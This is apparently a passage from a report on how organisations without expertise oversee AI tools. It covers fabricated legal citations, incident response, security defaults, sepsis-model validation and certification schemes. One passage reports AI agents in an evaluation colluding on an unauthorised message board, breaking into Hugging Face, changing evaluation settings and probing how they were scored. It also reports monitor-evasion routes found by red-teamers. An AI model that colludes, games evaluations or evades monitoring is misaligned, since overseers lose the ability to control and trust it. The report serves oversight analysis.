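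Non-programmers can still review a program's output well. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must follow and spots the case it handles wrongly at the end of the month. Such an accountant could find the refund error without reading any code.

Other faults do not appear in the results. Suppose an employee at the recruitment firm asks an agent to build a program that sorts CVs. The employee can compare its rankings with their own judgement. But if the program also copies applicants' details to a public folder, the rankings will look the same. The agent might ask permission before creating the folder, but the request would be a technical command the employee cannot interpret. Asking the agent to explain the command would help only if the explanation were accurate and the employee recognised the danger.

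In that situation, the approval step fails the test for the expertise assumption because the employee has no sound basis for refusing. The usage data do not measure how many non-programmers release generated code to customers or colleagues, so the scale of this problem is unknown.

### Unnoticed errors and unanswered questions about time

The X-ray team's count, the developers' recollections and the records of interruptions all omit errors that nobody noticed. A low number of corrections could therefore mean that the agent made few mistakes or that its overseers missed many.

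Watching reviewers work also doesn't show whether they miss errors because they lack time or because they lack skill. The developer who skims a long change might find more errors with another hour, but the one who did not know Go might need months of practice. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers more time with the same outputs, then comparing their catch rates and false-alarm rates with those of the other reviewers. Until someone does, a deployer whose reviewers miss errors cannot tell from these studies whether to give them more time or find different reviewers.

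## Case reports of missing or failed checks

Court cases are a rare source of evidence about errors that a reviewer missed, because the opposing side has a strong reason to look for them. Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions and must check that the ones they cite are real. A language model asked for supporting decisions can invent one with a plausible name and page number. If the opposing lawyer or the judge notices and the judge writes about it, the failed check becomes part of the public record.

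Such cases drew wide attention in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Courts around the world have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project.

### Which law firms appear in the cases

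The French lawyer and data scientist Charlotin keeps a public database of these decisions. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, used it to find out what kind of lawyer was involved. Pfefferkorn downloaded the American entries in October 2025 and kept those concerning lawyers or paralegals. Removing a duplicate and two cases that actually concerned people without a lawyer left 114 cases, decided between June 2023 and 7 October 2025.

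Pfefferkorn then read the court orders to identify the lawyers and looked up the size of their firms, sometimes having to guess that a lawyer worked alone. Some filings involved more than one firm, so the total is 129.

| Lawyers at the firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–1,000 | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government bodies | 2 | 1.6% |

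Solo lawyers and firms of up to 25 therefore make up 90% of the total. Five lawyers, all at firms of this size, account for 12 of the 114 cases, and one of them appeared in four cases within 30 days. Counting each of the five only once still gives a share of about 89%.

The figures cover only the filings that went wrong, so they do not establish that small firms check their work less carefully, whether for lack of staff or any other reason. Pfefferkorn describes the legal profession as "dominated by small and solo practices". If those practices file 90% of the briefs written with AI, they would make up 90% of the cases even if every firm were equally careful.

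Let *s* be small firms' share of the cases and *b* their share of all AI-assisted filings. Their rate of caught errors, relative to that of larger firms, is then:

Relative rate = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

With *s* at 90%, the answer depends entirely on *b*, which nobody has measured.

| Small firms' share of AI-assisted filings | Their rate of caught errors compared with larger firms |
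|---|---|
| 60% | 6 times as high |
| 75% | 3 times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 95% | About half as high |

Knowing *b* would only partly answer the question, because the formula compares caught errors. A large firm's opponents may have the staff to look up every citation, which would make its errors more likely to be found. But a large firm may also be quicker to withdraw a bad brief before a judge writes about it. Small firms might also use different AI tools, in which case a higher rate of false citations would be partly due to the tools.

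*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Stanford study of AI use in 127,518 complaints, the documents that open a civil lawsuit, from four county courts. In Santa Clara County, California, the researchers estimated that about one in 20 complaints filed by lawyers showed signs of AI help in 2024, and about one in three in 2026. Such estimates are fragile. Changing one setting in the detection software raised the share of one sample flagged as AI-written from roughly 10% to roughly 98%, so the researchers used documented hallucination cases to calibrate their estimates. A similar estimate for each size of firm would give a rough value of *b*, though complaints usually cite fewer precedents than briefs do.

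The data are better for science than for law. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone, and the problem was especially pronounced among small and early-career teams. The audit checked the papers themselves rather than relying on complaints, so the base-rate objection is much weaker here. The audit makes a real difference between small and large law firms more plausible, but scientific teams and law firms check their work in very different ways.

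### The count in late 2026

Charlotin's database grew from about 712 cases at the end of 2025 (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Bloomberg Law, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert, 2026).

Most American entries concern people who represent themselves in court. The table combines Pfefferkorn's figures with later counts from eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren’t as Bad as You Think* and from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The last column omits the few entries that concern neither group.

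| American entries, running total | People without a lawyer | Lawyers | Share without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 160 | 114 | 58% |
| March 2026 | 412 | 257 | 62% |
| October 2026 | 885 | 587 | 60% |

The number of entries increased more than fivefold in a year, while the proportions barely changed. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate collection of 100 British entries, people without a lawyer account for 64% and lawyers for 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Some of the entries are only suspected AI errors. Lee also warns that the percentages do not establish how often each group makes mistakes, and the same objection applies to firm size.

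Unlike careless lawyers, these litigants have nobody with legal training to read a document before it reaches the court, so the opposing lawyer and the judge must act as its first qualified reviewers. A federal judge in Laredo, Texas, wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their false citations.

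The number of new cases may be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, about 230 more than the database contained at the end of December 2025. If Charlotin found those extra cases late, the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too, and some of the fall may disappear.

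Charlotin credits better AI tools for most of the fall, but earlier evidence is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive ChatGPT models. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with the early models to 1.2% with the best model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones, which gives a reviewer more to check. The experiment ended before the 2026 models, so it does not contradict Charlotin's explanation for this year.

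Charlotin told Robert that the total is not large, all things considered. That is reasonable given how many documents courts receive, but the database includes only decisions in which a court dealt with the matter, so it omits false citations that nobody noticed.

### Failures at large firms and public bodies

In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prestigious law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion containing AI hallucinations. The firm listed around three dozen errors, some of them clerical and unrelated to AI, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. Lawyers at an opposing firm had found the errors.

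Two checks failed in succession at Sullivan & Cromwell, a firm with plenty of qualified staff. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked whether they did. It also had a separate procedure for reviewing citations. In a letter quoted in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm admitted that the people preparing the motion did not follow the AI policy and that the citation review then missed the errors.

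In the Delaware case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge's order of 1 July (Will, 2026) describes a brief that the firm Richards, Layton & Finger filed on 22 January. Five days later, the opposing lawyers pointed out invented citations and quotations. The firm's lawyer filed a correction the next day, but it mostly removed the quotation marks and kept the false statements about what the courts had decided. For example, it still attributed a general principle about company fiduciaries to a 2002 decision that concerned the use of company money for personal benefit and did not contain the principle.

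The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI tool, according to Brinsa. A junior lawyer and a paralegal were assigned to check the citations, and the lawyer who signed the brief filed it without looking at the cited decisions. Will ruled that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, much less to an AI program.

The firm's written policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training. Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) also records. Will saw no use in ordering more training for the lawyer, who already led it.

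Public bodies have made the same mistake. Britain's Crown Prosecution Service cited two fake cases in written submissions to the High Court, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026). Brinsa describes a US federal prosecutor who filed invented quotations and then told the court that the document was a draft filed by mistake. Justice Department investigators found that the prosecutor had knowingly misled the court.

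A handful of prominent cases show that policies, training and qualified staff are not enough to prevent missing or failed checks. They cannot show that large organisations fail as often as small ones.

### Why lawyers skip a cheap check

Some mistakes in a legal brief are much easier to detect than others. The table draws on Hicks and on Liu and colleagues.

| Mistake | What exposes it | Who can do it |
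|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking it up in a database | Almost anyone |
| The quotation is invented | Searching the text of the decision | Almost anyone who can get the text |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with the official page numbers, often only in a paid database | Someone with a subscription |
| A later court overturned the decision | A service that tracks this, usually paid | Someone with a subscription |
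| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the decision carefully | Usually a lawyer |
| The argument harms the client | Knowledge of the client and the dispute | A lawyer on the case |

These cases became famous for citing decisions that do not exist, the mistake at the top of the table. Free Law Project offers a free search page that takes a citation and shows the matching decision. If a brief cites 30 decisions and each lookup takes a minute, an assistant with no legal training could confirm in half an hour that they exist. The qualified people in these cases skipped a step that required almost no skill. The errors in the experiments on code and medical images are better evidence about reviewers' skill, because those reviewers had a much harder job.

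One possible explanation is that the lawyers did not know AI tools could be wrong. Pfefferkorn found this in many of the earlier cases, and a short course could correct it. But ignorance of the risk cannot explain the Delaware brief, whose signatory taught others about it.

Liu and colleagues cite several lawyers who gave judges another explanation, lack of time. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer said that colleagues had sent the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but fined all but the local lawyer. Time pressure may be worst at small firms, where nobody else can take over the work before a deadline.

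Tools matter less for confirming that a case exists than for the checks further down the table, but free databases have gaps. Free Law Project's lookup returned no result for 132 genuine citations in the material that Liu and colleagues used. A lawyer who finds nothing there has to search elsewhere, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 per query. In Canada, one free service covers all the courts, so a tribunal could reasonably say that verifying a citation takes "a simple search".

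None of these explanations seems sufficient at Sullivan & Cromwell. The firm could afford any database, and its AI users had to take the training. Habit is a more likely cause, including assuming that a colleague has done the check, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified in hiring.

Lack of skill probably contributed to some cases too, especially those where the brief misdescribed a real decision. How much each cause contributed cannot be determined from the public record, because nearly all the explanations come from lawyers hoping for a lighter penalty, and it is less embarrassing to admit being too busy than to admit not understanding a decision.

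Missing checks and failed checks call for different responses from a deployer. If a firm's lawyers never open the cases they cite, hiring a better lawyer would help little, but requiring someone to open every cited case before filing would help a lot. That rule would not help a person who opens a real case but cannot tell what the court decided.

Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked AI agents to find them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84% of the errors overall but only 53% of the wrong page numbers, and about six in ten of the passages it flagged contained no planted error. Claude Code, running a newer model, found only 63% of the errors, but 76% of the passages it flagged did contain errors. Either tool could save time, but someone would still have to check the flagged passages. The agents also found more than ten citation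 mistakes that people had made in briefs written before language models were in use.

### What an incident responder does

A lookup before filing would have prevented most of these failures. Other failures happen while a system is running, and somebody then has to limit the damage. The American standards agency NIST revised its general guidance on this work in 2025, in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. The guidance divides the work into detecting, responding to and recovering from incidents, and treats preparation as part of everyday management. NIST wrote it for cybersecurity, but the same stages fit an AI tool that fails without an attacker. The table divides responding into three tasks and adds a judgement about who can do each one.

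| Stage | What the deployer can do | What usually needs the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Notice odd results, complaints or account activity | Compare many customers and search the system's internal records |
| Assess | Find the patients, customers or files affected | Work out what the model did and whether a change to it was the cause |
| Contain | Switch the tool off or remove its access to other systems | Withdraw a faulty version everywhere |
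| Recover | Restore files and redo bad decisions by hand | Repair the model and test the repair |
| Report | Tell the people affected, the provider and any authority the law specifies | Warn other customers |

Containment often takes the least expertise. If the head-scan tool starts missing small bleeds, the emergency doctor at the small hospital can stop using it without knowing why it fails, as long as the hospital has said in advance who may do so and how to manage without the tool. Assessment is much harder because a radiologist has to find the scans the tool misread, and it may take the provider's engineers to establish whether a new scanner or a software update caused the problem.

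An organisation without a responder can prepare to contain an incident by writing a one-page list of each AI system, what it can reach, how to switch it off and whom to call at the provider. The page would not help with detection, which in most small organisations will depend on an employee or a customer noticing that something looks wrong.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber-security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its investigation the following month in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation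 was scored.

On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed evaluation settings, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

METR studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so its findings are a better guide to assessment than to how quickly staff at either company raised the alarm. A later METR report, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), is more relevant to detection. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI was using on 21 July to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, a form of training, when their tests began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of models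 at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

OpenAI had far more expertise than almost any deployer, but its monitoring still had large gaps. Access to information mattered as much as expert staff. An organisation attacked by AI agents can see what happens on its own computers, but it must rely on whoever runs the agents to learn what their reasoning was and how many took part.

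If the target had been a small company without a security team, and someone there had noticed, the company could have disconnected the affected service, cancelled its passwords and access keys, restored a clean backup and paid for outside help. But it could not have known whether the agents would come back, and only OpenAI could have shut them down. This is a strong argument for requiring those who test or run agents to monitor them and provide a contact who answers at any hour.

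### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered that month, the attackers prepared for months and hijacked an AI tool.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that Binance's AI tool was the only new element of the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. If Segal is right, most of the opportunities to stop the theft lay in ordinary security work. Whatever Binance's staff noticed during the attackers' months of preparation was not enough to stop them.

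The AI tool matters for smaller deployers because many are now connecting similar tools to their own systems. The 12-person recruitment firm, which has an agent connected to its mailbox, would probably not detect a patient attacker. Besides restricting the agent's permissions, the firm could limit potential losses by requiring a second person to confirm any large payment by telephone.

After a theft, acting quickly matters more than understanding what happened. Even an employee with no technical training can call the bank, which can sometimes stop a transfer. Cryptocurrency payments are usually irreversible, so even good responders may contain the theft too late to recover much.

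### Failures that leave no report

Case reports contain only failures that somebody noticed, and usually only those that somebody else had a reason to write about. A court may write about a false citation from a solo lawyer as readily as one from a large firm, so small firms are easy to find in Charlotin's database. Reports of security incidents, however, tend to cover larger cases. Journalists covered Binance because of the sum involved, and in November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A leak of 300 CVs from a recruitment firm would attract much less attention, even if the firm discovered it.

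Most deployers also have no equivalent of opposing counsel. In the Delaware case, the opponents needed five days to find false citations that the firm's own checks had missed. When a tool misses a small bleed on a scan, no trained adversary rereads the scan to prove the hospital wrong. The patient may return in a worse condition, and the staff may never connect this with the tool.

In the scientific audit, Yin reports that checks by preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references, although anyone could have looked them up. Courts could run a similar audit by checking every citation in a random sample of briefs, which would also supply the missing figures on large and small firms. For the head-scan tool, the equivalent is local evaluation, as long as the sample includes scans on which the tool found nothing.

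## Moving or sharing the expertise

A small hospital that cannot check its own scans may be able to rely on outside experts. The provider could build safeguards into the tool, several hospitals could share a team of experts, or an auditor could certify the tool. In each case the expert does not work for the deployer, so someone has to pay for the work and give the expert access to the right data. Small organisations have long had the same problem with computer security, and some of the best evidence on what providers can do for them comes from that field.

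### The security poverty line

In 2011 the security specialist Wendy Nather coined the term "security poverty line" for the divide between organisations that can protect their systems properly and those that cannot. Herr, Morgus and colleagues (2022) write in *Buying down risk* that organisations fall below the line because they lack money, expertise, technical capability or influence over their suppliers. In a British survey they cite, 36% of small and medium-sized firms placed themselves below it in 2019. According to Jisc, a technology body for British universities, Nather has also argued that most security guidance and tools suit organisations above the line.

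Security advice does little for a firm with nobody to follow it, so in October 2019 Microsoft began giving new business customers "security defaults", which include asking users for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Customers get the defaults whatever licence they buy, and an administrator can switch them off. Weinert (2022), in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*, reported that more than 30 million organisations had these defaults and that most left them on. Their accounts were compromised 80% less than those of Microsoft's business customers overall.

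That is a vendor's own comparison, and the two groups differed in other ways. The organisations with defaults were mostly newer customers, who may have had fewer forgotten accounts and less outdated software. The defaults may therefore not account for the full 80%. But more than 99.9% of the hacked accounts Microsoft examined lacked the second proof of identity, so the defaults probably prevented many break-ins.

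Narrow default permissions for AI agents follow the same idea. Defaults work when one setting suits nearly everybody. Almost every firm benefits from two-factor authentication, but the risk level at which a system should alert a doctor depends on the hospital's patients and staffing.

### Secure by design

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tried to get the software industry to take on more of this work. It launched its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023 and added a pledge in May 2024. Companies that signed promised to work for a year towards seven goals, including using multi-factor authentication more widely, reducing default passwords and getting more customers to install security updates. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* describes the promise as voluntary and not legally binding.

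Six months later, 248 companies had signed, and about 15 had published reports showing measurable progress, according to The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*. Many of the rest still had time. CISA did not plan to remove companies that failed to report, because it wanted customers to see who had kept their promise. It hoped an outside organisation would judge the results.

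CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* records that Fortinet, a maker of security equipment, began requiring customers to receive automatic updates, and that the data company Snowflake announced it would block password-only logins. A customer with no security staff benefits from both changes without doing anything. However, signatures and company reports do not show that customers suffered fewer break-ins.

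Publicity may not be enough. Easterly, then CISA's director, notes in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem* that ten of 13 software defects labelled "unforgivable" in 2007 were still on a list of the most dangerous weaknesses in 2024. The pledge was too new to have changed that list, but the industry had known about the defects for 17 years.

CISA wanted firmer commitments in the pledge, but software companies resisted, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The two officials running the campaign left in April 2025. The number of signatories has still grown, reaching 367 by July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). But CISA has less money and influence than it did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). A government that wants AI providers to protect small customers should therefore expect a voluntary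 pledge to attract signatures more easily than proof of results.

### Making the provider pay

Liability would give providers a stronger incentive to do the checks their customers cannot do, because they would have to compensate people their products harm. On the campaign's first anniversary, Dark Reading's *CISA's Secure by Design Initiative at 1* argued that responsibility would not truly shift from users to manufacturers without liability, and that only legislation could introduce it.

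In American medicine, the clinicians and hospitals deploying an AI tool are currently often liable once it is in use, according to Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*. They add that both groups are often poorly equipped to guard against misuse and automation bias.

Moving liability to the provider would not address harm that nobody traces to the tool. If a patient sues, the provider may blame the hospital's new scanner. A provider could also protect itself by stating in its instructions that every hospital must validate the tool locally, which would return the task to hospitals that cannot do it. A liability rule would help small deployers more if it made providers responsible for failures in ordinary use by the kinds of customers they knowingly sell to.

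### One sepsis model at many hospitals

Epic, an American supplier of health records software, sells a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can be fatal without prompt treatment. Hundreds of hospitals use the model, so its history shows how much a provider can do centrally.

Researchers commonly measure such a model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Version 1 used the same fixed formula everywhere. When outside researchers tested it, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*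 found that Epic's models generally did worse in outside tests than Epic had reported.

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four major health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The studies of the two versions used different hospitals and methods, so the comparison is rough, but the new version seems considerably better. Results still varied a lot between institutions, and most alerts were false. The paper advised hospitals to validate the model locally.

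Version 2 also makes central test results harder to interpret. When each hospital's copy has learned from different records, a laboratory's result for one copy may not hold for another, though the laboratory can still test the method that produces the copies.

A small hospital may not have enough records to adjust a model to its own patients. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examined a network with one large site and two much smaller ones, which had less data than guidelines recommend for this adjustment. Models from the large site ranked patients only slightly differently at the small sites, but their calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, became moderately worse. For example, a badly calibrated model might give a group of patients a 20% risk of sepsis when only 8% develop it.

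Even a model that works equally well everywhere can be less useful at a small hospital. Suppose it detects 80% of patients with sepsis and raises a false alert for 10% of the others. At a large hospital where 6% of patients have sepsis, it gives 48 correct alerts and 94 false ones per 1,000 patients, so about one alert in three is right. At a small hospital where 2% have it, it gives 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so about one in seven is right. Staff who see six false alerts for every correct one may start ignoring them.

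Suppose the small hospital admits 500 patients a year, ten of whom have sepsis, and a change in its laboratory reduces the share of cases the model detects from 80% to 60%. The hospital investigates if the model detects five or fewer of the ten. That would happen in about 3% of years if the model still detected 80% of cases, and in 37% of years after the drop to 60%. The hospital would therefore miss the decline in nearly two years out of three, even if it knew exactly which patients had sepsis.

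Ten such hospitals could pool their cases, 100 in total, and investigate the model if it detected 72 or fewer. If the model's performance had declined at all ten, they would almost certainly find out within a year. If it had declined at only one, they would have about a one in ten chance of finding out from the pooled data. Sharing data therefore helps most with faults that hospitals have in common.

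The table applies this to different kinds of failure. The entries are judgements about a typical case.

| Failure | Central testing | The small hospital's own data |
|---|---|---|
| The software calculates the score wrongly everywhere | Finds it, and one repair helps every customer | May reveal it eventually |
| The model ranks patients poorly in general | Finds it with a large sample | Too few cases |
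| The model does badly for a small group of patients | Finds it if the test data include enough of them | Far too few cases |
| Sepsis is rarer here, so most alerts are false | Can predict it if the hospital supplies its sepsis rate | A simple count shows it |
| The hospital's software sends a blood test result to the wrong field | Misses it | Comparing a few records by hand can show it |
| Alerts arrive after doctors have already started treatment | Misses it | Comparing the times shows it |
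| Accuracy falls after a change in the laboratory | Misses it unless the hospital keeps sending data | Takes years to show up, unless the fall is large |

A small hospital that buys a centrally tested model should probably spend its limited review time checking the model's connections, its timing and the number of false alerts. A nurse and an IT technician could do much of that work. Measuring accuracy takes more patients than the hospital has, so the model's provider or a group of hospitals would have to do it.

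A hospital that finds a fault may not be able to correct it. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, researchers comparing two commercial X-ray tools could not adjust them to their own hospital because the underlying scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both. A buyer could ask for these in the contract, but a small buyer has little bargaining power.

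### Testing laboratories that never opened

In late 2024 Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, said he knew of no American health system that could do the validation AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works*. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, had proposed a national network of testing laboratories at the end of 2023. CHAI planned roughly 30 laboratories, so that the test data would reflect patients in different regions. The laboratories would have no commercial ties to the companies whose models they tested, and would publish results in a standard format like a nutrition label.

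By October 2024 CHAI had drafted rules for certifying the laboratories, and its chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two would be running by the end of the year. At a meeting that month, about 80 people from member organisations were still discussing who the customers would be, who would pay, and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that CHAI dropped the plan early in 2025. Anderson now calls the plan a mistake.

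Anderson's explanation is that hospitals were more interested in monitoring tools after installation than in testing them before purchase. One of the country's richest hospitals told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Federal health officials attacked CHAI in October 2025 and refused to make taxpayers fund such laboratories, but CHAI had already abandoned them. Money and demand were therefore probably bigger obstacles at first than politics, although the change of government in January 2025 had removed the plan's most powerful supporters.

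CHAI turned to a group of partner companies, most of which sell software that helps hospitals manage their AI. One of them, BeeKeeper AI, came closer to the original idea. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and Morehouse School of Medicine supplied records without patients' names, and BeeKeeper could run different companies' heart failure models on them in a secure environment. Hospitals then don't have to assemble their own test data, but the results describe patients in New York and Atlanta. A model that works for those patients may not work for patients in rural Montana, so a hospital there could use the results mainly to rule out models that performed badly.

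There is still demand for outside help. In June 2026 the federal health department summarised responses to a request for comments, in which the health sector wanted help with governance and with evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*). The following month CHAI began an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and introduce generative AI (PYMNTS, 2026, *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI*).

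### Support networks and borrowed staff

The Health AI Partnership, led from Duke University, provides expert advice instead of testing products. In 2024 it began supporting one community hospital and four health centres that serve poorer communities. Each chose a tool it wanted to use, and two chose software that writes clinical notes. Experts from larger institutions hold monthly sessions on good practice and office hours for individual questions. Charities pay for the programme.

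Gulamali and colleagues, many of whom work for organisations that could provide such help, want governments to fund similar networks nationwide. They had commissioned an independent evaluation but had no results when they wrote in October 2025. The United States has about 1,500 community health centres and 6,200 hospitals, and the pilot reached roughly one in 1,500 of them. The Duke institute behind the partnership (DIHI, 2026) describes the network as established and reports a technical assistance programme alongside it.

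Gulamali and colleagues draw their main evidence from the adoption of electronic health records. From 2010 the federal government funded regional centres that helped small practices adopt these records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted at least part of such a system, compared with 58% of other practices. Practices that asked for help were probably keener to begin with, so the centres may not account for the whole difference. Getting a practice to install software is also easier than getting it to notice when the software is wrong. Gulamali and colleagues accept that an AI programme should measure safe and effective use as well as adoption.

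Even with the network, a small hospital still has to find staff. Gulamali and colleagues recommend a local team with a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician who champions the tool and a senior executive. People from outside the hospital can fill some of these roles. At the small hospital with one emergency doctor on at night, that doctor might be the team's clinician, and somebody would have to cover the shift during meetings.

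Organisations that already serve many deployers could extend expert review to more places. *AI in Safety Net Facilities* (Stoll, 2025) reports that OCHIN, a nonprofit that provides technology to clinics with little money, serves more than 300 independent organisations. OCHIN could check a tool once for many clinics with similar patients. Professional bodies can also help. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* describes two American College of Radiology services, one for testing models on a department's own images and another for monitoring them in use. A department still needs someone to establish the correct readings.

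In computer security, a small firm can pay a monthly fee to a managed service, a company whose staff watch many customers' systems. Herr and colleagues recommend that the American government subsidise basic services of this kind, such as email filtering and control of who can log in, but they give no figures on how well these work. Like an in-house security team, such a service might stop a data leak at the recruitment firm but would not notice an AI agent ranking good candidates last.

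Regulators offer more limited help. Britain gives small firms preparing for its Cyber Essentials security certificate a free 30-minute consultation with an approved adviser, and eligible certified firms get insurance with a 24-hour emergency helpline, according to the UK government's *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*. An adviser could identify a missing password rule in 30 minutes, but evaluating a sepsis model would take longer.

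A regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a new system under a regulator's supervision, lets the regulator examine the system much more closely. A 2026 Connecticut law directs the state to plan one for AI, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*. Sandboxes mostly suit developers with a new product. A hospital could benefit from what the regulator learns, but would have to oversee the system without the regulator's help once the trial ended.

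### What a certificate covers

A buyer who cannot test a tool may look for a certificate instead. In health care, the certificates available so far mostly cover organisations. URAC, an American accreditation body, began accrediting developers and users of AI in September 2025. Its chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that URAC looks at the quality of the organisation's programme, "not the commas or the coding in the tool".

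The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published AI guidance with CHAI in September 2025 that recommended local validation and monitoring. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that the guidance is not binding. A voluntary certification followed in June 2026 and is also open to small rural hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certification does not evaluate individual AI products.

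| Scheme | What it covers | Who checks | What a small hospital still does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| URAC accreditation | How a developer or user manages AI | URAC | Whether a particular tool is accurate |
| Joint Commission certificate | How a hospital governs its AI | The Joint Commission | Whether the tools that hospital uses would work elsewhere |
| Consumer Technology Association standard | Data, testing and explanations for a predictive health tool | The company itself | Whether the company's declaration is true |
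| Cyber Essentials | Five basic security controls | An assessor verifies the organisation's own answers | Whether the controls work in practice |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | The same five controls | An independent tester | Anything beyond those controls |

The British scheme has the best evidence of results. Organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, according to government figures in The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Careful organisations are more likely to apply for a certificate, so some of that gap would exist without the scheme. But a real benefit is plausible, because the controls are specific and an organisation can confirm they are in place. An AI certificate for "good governance" is less directly connected to whether a tool misses a bleed.

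Few small organisations have adopted Cyber Essentials. In early 2024, about 31,000 held a certificate, out of more than five million eligible. Some large British banks have promised to include the scheme in their supplier requirements, which may raise the number. A hospital group could similarly require certification from its AI suppliers, and small hospitals that bought the same products would benefit without negotiating anything themselves.

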